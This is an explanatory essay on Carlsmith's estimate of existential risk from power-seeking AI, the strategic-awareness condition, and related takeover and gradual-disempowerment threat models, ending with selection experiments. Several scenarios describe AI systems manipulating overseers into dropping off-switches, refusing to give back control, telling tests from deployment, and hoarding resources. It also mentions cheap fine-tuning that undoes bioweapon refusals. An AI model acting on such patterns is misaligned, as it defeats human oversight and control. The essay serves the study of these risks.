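# How the strategic-awareness premise affects estimates of AI catastrophe

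## What is the strategic-awareness premise, and where does it enter the estimate?

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have tried to estimate the probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

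The best known of these estimates is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimates how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems outside human control will have permanently taken power from humanity. He counts only systems that outperform people at important work, make plans, and have "strategic awareness", which means roughly that they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. This last requirement is the strategic-awareness premise. It is part of the definition of the systems that Carlsmith's numbered premises are about. Despite its name, it is not one of those premises and has no probability of its own.

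### The six premises

Carlsmith's method is a premise decomposition. He breaks the claim that AI will cause this kind of catastrophe into steps, gives each step a credence, and multiplies the credences together. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability: someone with a credence of 65 percent in rain thinks rain likelier than not, but would not be astonished by a dry day. Every credence after the first is conditional, meaning that Carlsmith supposes all the earlier steps to be true before he judges the next one. In symbols, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

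P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Conditioning on the earlier premises matters a good deal. For premise 5, Carlsmith supposes that AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage and asks whether things will get much worse. Someone who judged that premise without first imagining such a world would probably give it too low a probability. Carlsmith lists this among the ways his method can go wrong.

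The premises concern "APS" systems, named for their advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

| By 2070: | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
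| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the cheapest wood for tables happens to burn easily, then there are incentives, in his sense, to build flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table for its flammability. Similarly, developers could have incentives to build APS systems just because that turned out to be the easiest way to get something useful.

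In premises 3 to 5, power-seeking always means misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with an AI system's objectives lead it to try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. A system with faulty objectives does not necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it sends electricity to only one. People might suffer badly, but the system is not trying to acquire anything or to stop engineers from correcting it. Carlsmith equates the trillion dollars of damage with about six Hurricane Katrinas.

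The product comes to 5.1 percent, which he rounds to 5. This is strictly a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, so he would raise it by a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he did not change the six credences in the text. He doesn't treat any of these figures as firm. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he says his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

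### What counts as strategic awareness

The first of the three APS properties, advanced capability, means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power when done very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. A system need not be better than people at everything, and Carlsmith deliberately sets the bar below what other writers call "superintelligence".

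Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A model here is whatever inside the system lets it predict an action's results. Thermostats and forest fires don't plan in this way, but AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does, and so, as far as Carlsmith can tell, do various self-driving cars.

For a system to be strategically aware, those models must "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power over humans" and over the physical environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the models would let the system answer two questions about as well as a person could: what would happen if it had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

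AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. It can look many moves ahead, but it has no representation of the computers it runs on. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too. As he understood them in 2021, they combined route-finding on a rather limited map with short-range predictions of what other road users would do, though he says he had not investigated the matter. These examples are well chosen because both kinds of system do plan, but with too narrow a model of the world.

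Carlsmith counts a system as strategically aware if an observer could correctly predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had models of power and planned with them. The system need not contain anything that looks like an explicit theory of power, because "close enough" counts. This answers the objection that a neural network is only arithmetic and so cannot be aware of anything, but it leaves the boundary vague. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Carlsmith says the muddiness of this family of concepts is one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

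To be strategically aware, a system must use its knowledge of power in making plans, not just have it. A language model like GPT-3, which learns to predict text from large amounts of human writing, may pick up a great deal about money, elections and coups. If it is given the opening words of an excellent business plan, it will write the rest, but the result is only text in the form of a plan. Unless the model uses its knowledge of the world to choose words in order to bring about some outcome, it is not an agentic planner, and its knowledge of power does not make it strategically aware.

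Strategic awareness does not have to sit in one program. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive with several modules. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks them into tasks. No module by itself pursues the goal of running the company well, but the combined system does, so it can count as an APS system. His argument can therefore cover a catastrophe caused by a system whose components are all narrow.

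AI safety researchers more often speak of situational awareness, which is easy to confuse with strategic awareness. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes a situationally aware system as one that is aware that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or deployment. Researchers can test for this fairly directly. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, includes a task in which the model must use cues in a text to identify which stage of its own life cycle the text belongs to, such as evaluation or deployment.

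Situational awareness is a system's understanding of its own circumstances, while strategic awareness is its understanding of what power brings about. A system might spot every test its developers set and still have only a hazy idea of what would follow from controlling a data centre, or it might understand finance and politics superbly and be unable to tell a test from the real thing. The two overlap somewhat, because both of Carlsmith's test questions are about the system itself. A system can hardly work out what would follow from resisting shutdown if its models of the world don't include the fact that people can shut it down.

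Writers do not consistently distinguish strategic awareness from situational awareness. Hadshar's breakdown of the argument uses situational awareness where Carlsmith's uses strategic awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses "strategic awareness" for the fourth of five levels of situational awareness, at which a system reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. That is narrower than Carlsmith's condition, because a system could reach this level by inferring that a bad test result leads to retraining, without any idea of what money or extra computing power would let it do.

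In a later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith lists both kinds of awareness as things an AI system needs before its search for a good plan can turn up plans for taking over. He adds that an AI system with both may still not consider such plans. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee, for example, knows that armies exist but does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it. Strategic awareness makes deliberate power-seeking possible, but Carlsmith needs further premises to argue that it would happen.

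### Where awareness enters the number

Strategic awareness is part of the definition of "APS," so it enters the estimate through the first two premises. Premise 1 is about whether people will be able to build systems with all three properties. Carlsmith gives this 65 percent, with no separate figure for capable planners that lack awareness. Requiring awareness cannot raise the credence, and how much it lowers it, if at all, depends on how often the other two properties would occur without awareness.

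The strategic-awareness premise may exclude hardly any systems that already meet Carlsmith's capability condition. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that any system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy would be able to model power accurately, and so would already have strategic awareness. This is hard to dispute for strategy, but a system can also meet that condition through engineering or scientific research. A superb designer of computer chips has no obvious need to understand what happens when somebody seizes a power station, so for systems like that, strategic awareness is an additional requirement.

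Carlsmith gives premise 2 a probability of 80 percent. His doubt comes mainly from the possibility that planning and awareness together are not very useful or necessary, and that people will automate most work with collections of specialised systems or with networks that don't plan in the relevant sense. In support of the premise, he argues that tasks such as running a company or a military campaign seem to require an understanding of power. He also argues that developers who train systems on text from the internet would find it hard to keep them ignorant of power, and that awareness might emerge without being intended in sufficiently sophisticated systems.

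But he distrusts his intuition here, because people have often predicted that a machine would need some ability for a task because humans use it for that task, and he thinks such predictions have a poor record. The 20 percent covers planning and awareness jointly, so we can't tell from it how much is due to awareness.

The remaining four credences assume strategically aware systems. Premise 3 compares two sorts of APS system, premise 4 is about what deployed APS systems do, and premises 5 and 6 cover the consequences. Carlsmith's 40 percent on premise 5 is therefore his probability that AI disempowers humanity once strategically aware planners have done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, rather than once AI of any kind has done that much damage. A reader who thinks that systems without awareness could also end human control cannot fix the estimate by raising premise 5, because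 the earlier premises have already excluded those systems.

### Catastrophe without awareness

Suppose thousands of firms hand their purchasing to AI agents. Each year they drop the agents that do badly and copy the ones that have kept their contracts. Some versions happen to store records in a form that no rival can read, which makes them expensive to replace, so those versions spread. Decades later, nobody can change what the agents do or supply a city with food without them. None of the agents planned this, and none contains any representation of power. Unlike the modules of the automated chief executive, they did not plan it collectively either.

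Blind selection is a process, such as training, market competition or copying, that keeps whatever gains influence, even though no system in it represents power or plans to gain it. Carlsmith discusses a similar idea in a footnote about pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical machines that copy themselves without limit). He grants that these resemble power-seeking AI more closely than a nuclear spill does, because selection or design has made them good at spreading, but says that they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

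If the purchasing agents left humanity permanently unable to direct its own future, AI would have caused an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate does not include this case. How much of the risk of AI catastrophe does an estimate like his measure? If blind selection belongs in the total, is it a failure to align AI systems with what people want, or a structural risk, caused by the incentives and interactions of many actors with no single one at fault?

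## Which catastrophes does the premise leave out?

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate leaves out several kinds of AI catastrophe, including the purchasing-agent case. Most of the others have little to do with strategic awareness. For example, removing the awareness requirement would not make the estimate cover attacks by terrorists using AI tools.

In footnote 176, Carlsmith gives examples of power-seeking that does not fit all six premises. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A developer might accidentally release a power-seeking system that did not look attractive to deploy. Systems that don't qualify as APS might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two to the product to cover cases like these. In footnote 182, he notes that this addition still excludes any scenario that does not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such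 as AI systems that empower human actors in the wrong ways, or kinds of misalignment that lead to catastrophe without power-seeking. He does not estimate the probability of these scenarios.

The table sorts routes, or causal paths to catastrophe, by where they leave the six-premise argument. A route can bypass a premise that happens to be true. For example, a cult might kill most of humanity with a disease that an AI system designed, in a decade when several companies were also running APS systems. Premises 1 and 2 would be true, but they would have nothing to do with the deaths.

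| Route | Where it leaves the argument | Does the estimate count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems that jointly plan with awareness seek power | Nowhere | Yes |
| Someone builds a power-seeking APS system out of curiosity, or releases one by accident | Premise 2 or 3 | Only in the extra point or two |
| A system that is not APS seeks power | Premise 1 | Only in the extra point or two |
| People use AI to seize power or to kill on a vast scale | Premise 4: the AI does what its users intend | No |
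| People willingly hand power to AI systems, with disastrous results | Premise 4: the AI does not seek power in unintended ways | No |
| A misaligned system does catastrophic harm without seeking power | Premise 4: there is no power-seeking | No |
| Unaware systems gain power by blind selection | Premise 1, and perhaps premise 4 | Unclear |

### Narrow systems that plan together

None of the automated chief executive's modules is an APS system, so it seems at first to fall outside the estimate. Suppose the company makes batteries, and one module proposes buying the only mine that supplies the company's rivals. A second module, which predicts earnings, gives this plan a high score because its world model includes the effect on competitors who can't get ore. A third predicts that a panel of human judges would find the purchase legal and ethical. The last breaks the plan into tasks, such as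 raising money and approaching the mine's owners, and assigns them to other systems.

The plan generator only writes plans, so it is not an agentic planner. The earnings predictor has a suitable model of the world but doesn't choose anything. When connected, though, the modules pick a plan because of what controlling the mine would lead to, and then carry it out. The company's system as a whole therefore plans with strategic awareness, and the estimate would cover it if it sought power in ways its designers did not intend.

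The ethics module might not prevent that. It predicts what a panel would say, so a plan can pass if the panel would overlook its dangers. Carlsmith similarly argues that human ratings stop being a good guide to what people want once an AI system trained on them does things the raters cannot follow.

The designers in this example set out to build a planner, but Carlsmith also allows that modules could interact in unexpected ways and start to behave like an agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is mainly concerned with this unplanned version. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task that humans routinely perform, and argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. In its example, one agent coordinates the work on a financial report, a second searches for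 news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

A patchwork could be very capable without being strategically aware. Producing the financial report, for example, doesn't require a model of power. Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways in which agents might combine. They might form a group agent, as people do in a corporation, which might have representations and motives that its members lack. Or they might only trade with one another, so that prices combine their separate decisions into abilities that no participant has. A group agent could well be strategically aware, in which case the estimate would cover it. A market need not represent power anywhere, so the estimate may leave it out, as it does blind selection. An outside observer could have trouble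 telling which had formed, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI at all.

Most real organisations would include people as well. Carlsmith thinks that having humans do some of the sub-tasks, including oversight, could be a useful check. But if a person's work does not meaningfully constrain the system's overall behaviour, he says, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine does it. He counts agents that consist centrally of people, such as nations and corporations, as human, and in a later essay he declines to call something an "AI agent" if significant parts of it are humans. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues still count a collective that hires people for narrow or physical jobs as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense", provided that the collective alone sets the objectives and coordinates the work. So the estimate would probably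 include a firm whose AI modules choose the strategy while employees sign the forms, but not one whose directors choose the strategy.

### People with powerful tools

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. If the system had superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion and logistics but could not plan and had no strategic awareness, it could not decide by itself to take over anything. But an ambitious person could use it to take over by choosing when to act, breaking the work into jobs the system could do, hiding the campaign from the authorities, and running more copies as the campaign grew. If that person and a few friends ended up permanently ruling everyone else, humanity would have lost control of its future without any AI system understanding what was going on.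 This could happen sooner than a takeover by AI if systems become superhuman at such tasks before they become good strategists.

One could object that the person and the system together have all three APS properties, so they would resemble the automated chief executive and the premises would already cover them. One reply is that the pair differs from an aware AI system in ways that matter to anyone trying to stop it. Police, treaties and limits on access are ways of dealing with people, whereas keeping a dangerous planner from emerging during training is largely a technical problem. The person also has to send the system instructions, which leaves traces an investigator could find, while an aware system could keep its plans to itself. Finally, a person can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

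These are good reasons to keep the two dangers apart in practice, but they don't show whether the estimate covers a partnership in which a person does the strategic thinking. Carlsmith's definitions exclude it because they classify it as human. Even if it did count as an APS system, the person would have intended its attempt to gain power, and premise 4 requires power-seeking that designers did not intend.

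The limit on how much one person can direct is also a reason to doubt that such a campaign could reach the whole world. The obvious way around that limit is to let the systems make more of the decisions. Carlsmith finds it plausible that efficiency will push people in general to do this, because slow humans hold back fast systems. Someone who hands over enough decisions has built an APS system and may lose control of it, and the premises would cover any resulting catastrophe.

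Misuse would stay outside the estimate even if the tools were strategically aware. In a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that an AI system has "gone rogue" only if neither its user nor its designer intended its power-seeking. He imagines a doomsday cult that deploys an AI system to destroy the world, and a dictator who gives an AI general command of his army. The general has not gone rogue if it invades a neighbouring country as the dictator wished, but it has if it refuses to give the army back. The general presumably understands power very well in both cases, and the difference is whether the dictator wanted what it did.

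In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) thinks the debate pays too much attention to whether machines go rogue. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or runaway machines use it. He is particularly concerned about "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that are easy to make and use and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody knows of one yet, but superintelligent systems might quickly find one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never discovered.

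Nielsen describes a doomsday cult member asking such a system for help with a deadly virus. Developers can train their systems to refuse, but he doubts this protection would last. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies usually deal with dangers as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. He expects this to work for a while, but worries that a sudden jump in what individuals can do might catch institutions unprepared. He compares this to Admiral William Leahy telling President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

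In a postscript he replies to readers who took him to be saying that nobody should align superintelligence. He thinks controlling these systems may well be helpful, but that having control over them is not the same as being safe from them. He thinks alignment research can even add to the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up the development of more powerful ones.

If Nielsen is right, even a perfect estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI would be a poor guide to the total risk from AI. His argument has much less bearing on strategic awareness, because the machines he has in mind outperform people at virtually every cognitive task and would understand power at least as well as we do. His argument also doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe "from unintended AI behavior" and so leaves open how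 much risk comes from AI systems that do what somebody asked.

### Misaligned systems that do not seek power

Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid and cuts off one of two towns in certain storms. It is misaligned because the fault lies in its objectives. It would also be seeking power if, for example, it hacked into other computers to get better at working out how to supply the town it still serves. Without such power-seeking, Carlsmith sees no threat to humanity's whole future. A system like this may do a great deal of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people step in. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

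This exclusion can also apply to systems with strategic awareness. Carlsmith imagines an APS version of the grid system that understands power and plans strategically to favour one town, but never considers plans that involve gaining power. It would meet the definition in premise 1 but do nothing that counts towards premise 4. He thinks it would be great news for safety if such systems were easy to train. But he suspects that training them is a "delicate dance", because their planning would have to keep passing over a useful option that they could recognise.

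His argument that the harm stays limited is convincing for a single grid, but weaker when people have already given a system enormous power. Nielsen mentions the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were killed. A system like that could do catastrophic damage by malfunctioning, without gaining any new power, and people would have little time to correct it. (Such a malfunction would not be misalignment in Carlsmith's sense, because the system's objectives need not be faulty.) Correction might be easier if the faulty system ran a slower process, such as a country's food distribution, but only if people still knew how to do the job themselves.

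### Unaware systems that gain power anyway

Blind selection is the hard case because Carlsmith's reassurance about the grid assumes that a system that isn't trying to gain power won't end up with much more of it, and that people can take back the power it has. Neither assumption holds for the purchasing agents, which became indispensable without trying to and which nobody can now replace.

Whether Carlsmith's estimate covers non-APS agents that reliably win power depends on what counts as seeking it. Carlsmith defines power-seeking as "active efforts" to gain and maintain power. These agents make no such efforts, so on this reading footnote 182 excludes them from the estimate altogether. If any behaviour that reliably wins power counts as seeking it, they fall within the extra percentage point or two that footnote 176 adds for non-APS systems that seek power.

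In another footnote, Carlsmith gives the looser reading some support by sketching an argument for power-seeking without mentioning plans or awareness. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complicated situations, and we have reason to expect the same in a new one. If gaining power in the new situation would produce that outcome, we should expect the system to gain power there. But he says this reasoning is somewhat different from his own, and that the case for worry is strongest when it relies on something like agentic planning.

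The population of agents as a whole does not qualify as an APS system. Carlsmith counts something as a strategically aware planner if treating it as one gives the right predictions, and here it would give wrong ones. Suppose the government announces that in two years every firm must replace its purchasing software. A strategist would start work at once, perhaps by lobbying against the rule. The agents would carry on as before, because no version has yet lost a contract over the rule. If they did act before the deadline, that would be evidence that some part of the system represents the threat, and the selection would no longer be blind.

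One could also argue that the outcome was voluntary. Carlsmith does not count it as a loss of control when people hand power to AI systems without manipulation or coercion, and every firm in the example chose its agents freely. But in his original report, he sets a higher standard for humanity as a whole. If people are to share power with AI, he writes, they should choose to do so deliberately, "with full knowledge of what we were doing and why". The firms knew they were buying cheap purchasing software, but none knew that together they were giving up the ability to feed a city without it.

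## How could blind selection cause a catastrophe?

The purchasing agents became indispensable because some versions of them spread and others died out. The geneticist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that together produce natural selection in any population, living or not: its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three.

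The purchasing agents also meet the conditions for selection. They vary in how they store records, and each copy stores records the way the original did. Agents with unreadable records keep more contracts, so firms copy them more often.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system at other people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. He gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, applies the word to an AI system that helps people build cleverer systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because people then lose some control over what they have built.

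### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes how the mix of types in a population changes. A type's share grows at a rate equal to its present share multiplied by the gap between its own growth rate and the population's average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₙfₙ

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate, which biologists call its fitness, and f̄ is the average growth rate weighted by share. The equation contains only shares and growth rates, so a type that grows by cunning follows the same curve as one that grows because its file format makes it hard to switch away from, if they grow equally fast.

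Suppose that one type of agent starts with 1 percent of the market, and that each quarter its numbers grow 10 percent more than its rivals' numbers do. With only two groups to compare, the equation implies that the odds (the type's share divided by everyone else's) rise by the same factor every quarter. They start at 1 to 99, and the type has half the market when they reach 1 to 1. The number of quarters, t, is therefore given by

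1.1ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48

That is twelve years. If the advantage is 50 percent, it takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 11 quarters, which is less than three years.

In the slower case, the type has 3 percent of the market after three years and 9 percent after six, when a regulator might reasonably regard it as a minor product. It has half the market after twelve years and 91 percent after eighteen.

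The example assumes that the advantage never changes and that no new types appear. In a real market, rivals might copy the feature that gave the type its advantage, and the feature would then spread faster than the type. The equation also leaves out power. A brand of stapler could go from 1 percent of the market to 99 percent without anyone losing control of anything. Blind selection is dangerous only if the thing that spreads also makes people dependent on it or takes decisions away from them.

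### Who is aware in the published accounts?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tells two stories in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, powerful AI makes it much easier to reduce reported crime, for example, than to prevent crime, because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. People correct the measures for a while, but the system eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and they leave the corrections to trial and error too. Many people get richer in the meantime, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

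Some systems in the measurement story would probably be strategically aware, although the story doesn't require that, or require any system to want influence. Christiano expects the pursuit of profit to end in manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and it is hard to see how a system could capture a regulator without some model of what regulators can do.

In his other story, training tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. Policies that seek influence would score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. These systems would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and then stop cooperating. The search is blind, but the policies it finds understand the world in some detail, so Carlsmith's premises already cover them if they are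 capable enough.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes selection through competition between companies rather than in the laboratory. In its scenario, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, using digital currencies that regulators can't follow, and become a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are certain that the companies aren't working for their benefit, the facilities are too widespread, well defended and essential to basic needs to shut down. The web eventually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

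Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being left behind, and it ends the same way each time. He calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. Competition removes slow producers wherever they appear, so aligning or closing one company would not stop the process.

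The machines in Critch's production web run companies and negotiate deals, so by Carlsmith's test they would almost certainly be strategically aware. But the story doesn't require them ever to consider taking power from people. Critch says only that their objectives loosely amount to maximising production, and that the real objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters. People do eventually understand what is happening, but too late.

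Hendrycks's story begins without strategic awareness and ends with it. Some firms instruct their agents not to break the law, while others instruct them not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to win. Overseers check less and less as months go by without a mistake. The successful agents, which by then understand power very well, deliberately manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom and persuade them that an off-switch is an unnecessary risk. In his account, selection explains why these agents become common even if some developers build safe systems. It could work quickly, because millions of AI generations might pass in one human lifetime.

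Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control without coordinated power-seeking. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and labour has received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their wages and with them much of their say over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their labour.

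Selection here acts on firms and officials as well as on software, because decision-makers who insist on keeping people involved lose out to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to use the state to protect their jobs, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing policy and public opinion. People might grow richer in absolute terms while losing almost all their influence, or they might end up unable to afford land, energy and food.

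| Account | What drives the loss of control | Are the AI systems aware of power? | Do people see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurement | Trial and error on measurable goals | Some probably are, but they need not be | Only vaguely |
| Christiano, influence | Training that happens upon influence-seeking policies | Yes | They know the danger but not its size |
| Critch | Competition to produce | Probably, but they need not be | Yes, too late |
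| Hendrycks | Competition among agents and the firms that use them | Not at first, but later | Less and less, as they stop checking |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Machines replacing people in work and decisions | They need not be | Perhaps, but they struggle to coordinate |

None of these is a pure case of blind selection. Most of them describe AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, and such systems would probably understand power. But Critch, Kulveit and colleagues, and the measurement story add a route to catastrophe that doesn't depend on this understanding.

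*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios combine human disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. The pressure to automate depends on there always being a better machine to adopt, so a long pause in progress would give people time to decide which jobs they wanted back.

### The objection from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes them dangerous. They observe that dogs meet the conditions too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people chose which dogs would reproduce. An instinct to survive and gather resources nearly always helps a wild animal leave offspring, but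 under domestication the result depends on what the breeder wants.

Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Hendrycks considers the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting whether AI systems will be selfish.

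They also doubt that market competition makes technologies more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, partly because passengers care about safety. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the resulting settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that its designers understand it less well. But for most of history, breeders knew nothing about DNA and still got roughly the animals they wanted, although crop breeding sometimes produced poisonous plants.

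Boudry and Friederich acknowledge limits to their reassurance. They say that an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, and that these would be domesticated but not safe. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people worry less about selection than about the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will want power as a means to its ends. He says selection has been proven to produce selfish creatures.

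This is a good reply to the claim that competition will breed power-hungry machines. It is much weaker against the case of the purchasing agents, which don't seek power. Firms do select their agents, as breeders would, but they select for price and reliability and don't notice the unreadable records that come with them. An owner soon finds out if a dog bites, and everybody knows which airline has had a crash, but no single firm's accounts show a city's dependence on its software.

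People who select AI agents may also be unable to see much of what they are selecting. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents (2026)* includes a simulation of 512 users who copy more successful users' choice of AI assistant. They can tell one another which model they use, what general attitude they gave it and how well it does, but not what strategy it follows, because its user typically doesn't know.

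Biologists have since drawn a similar line between kinds of selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They fear that AI could move from the first to the second. Such AI might be dangerous even without human-level intelligence. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their argument that any system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert energy and other resources that people need to survive.

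### What the experiments found

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection can make a learner behave as if it had foresight, even when it is far too simple to have any. They studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by modelling its readers better, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

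In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point immediately but earns it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always learned to. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, giving up points in the current round to gain more in the next.

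Each learner's policy was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it can't have contained a model of the future, let alone of power. The outer loop kept the learners that happened to have invested in later rounds. Learners using Q-learning, a common learning method, also kept cooperating in three runs out of five, without an outer loop to copy and replace them.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site, using 20 recommenders and applying the outer loop every 10 steps. The loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change more and the mix of readers change faster. They tried to prevent these changes by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of a learner's investment would go to another learner. This worked well in the cooperation game but not on the news site. The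 researchers had built the site so that recommendations would change its readers, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of selection when such change is possible, not about how easily real readers change.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, found more elaborate unplanned behaviour in a game of hide-and-seek. Hiders were rewarded when none of them could be seen, and seekers when at least one could. Neither side was rewarded for touching the boxes and ramps in the arena. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before they built anything.

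The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort, and the hiders learned to lock every box first. Locking away the ramps is a small example of gaining control of resources and keeping them from opponents. Like AlphaGo, these agents knew nothing beyond the game. Unlike in the purchasing example, the agents learned by practicing against one another, with no copying of successful variants, and every game began in a fresh arena, so no advantage could build up from one game to the next.

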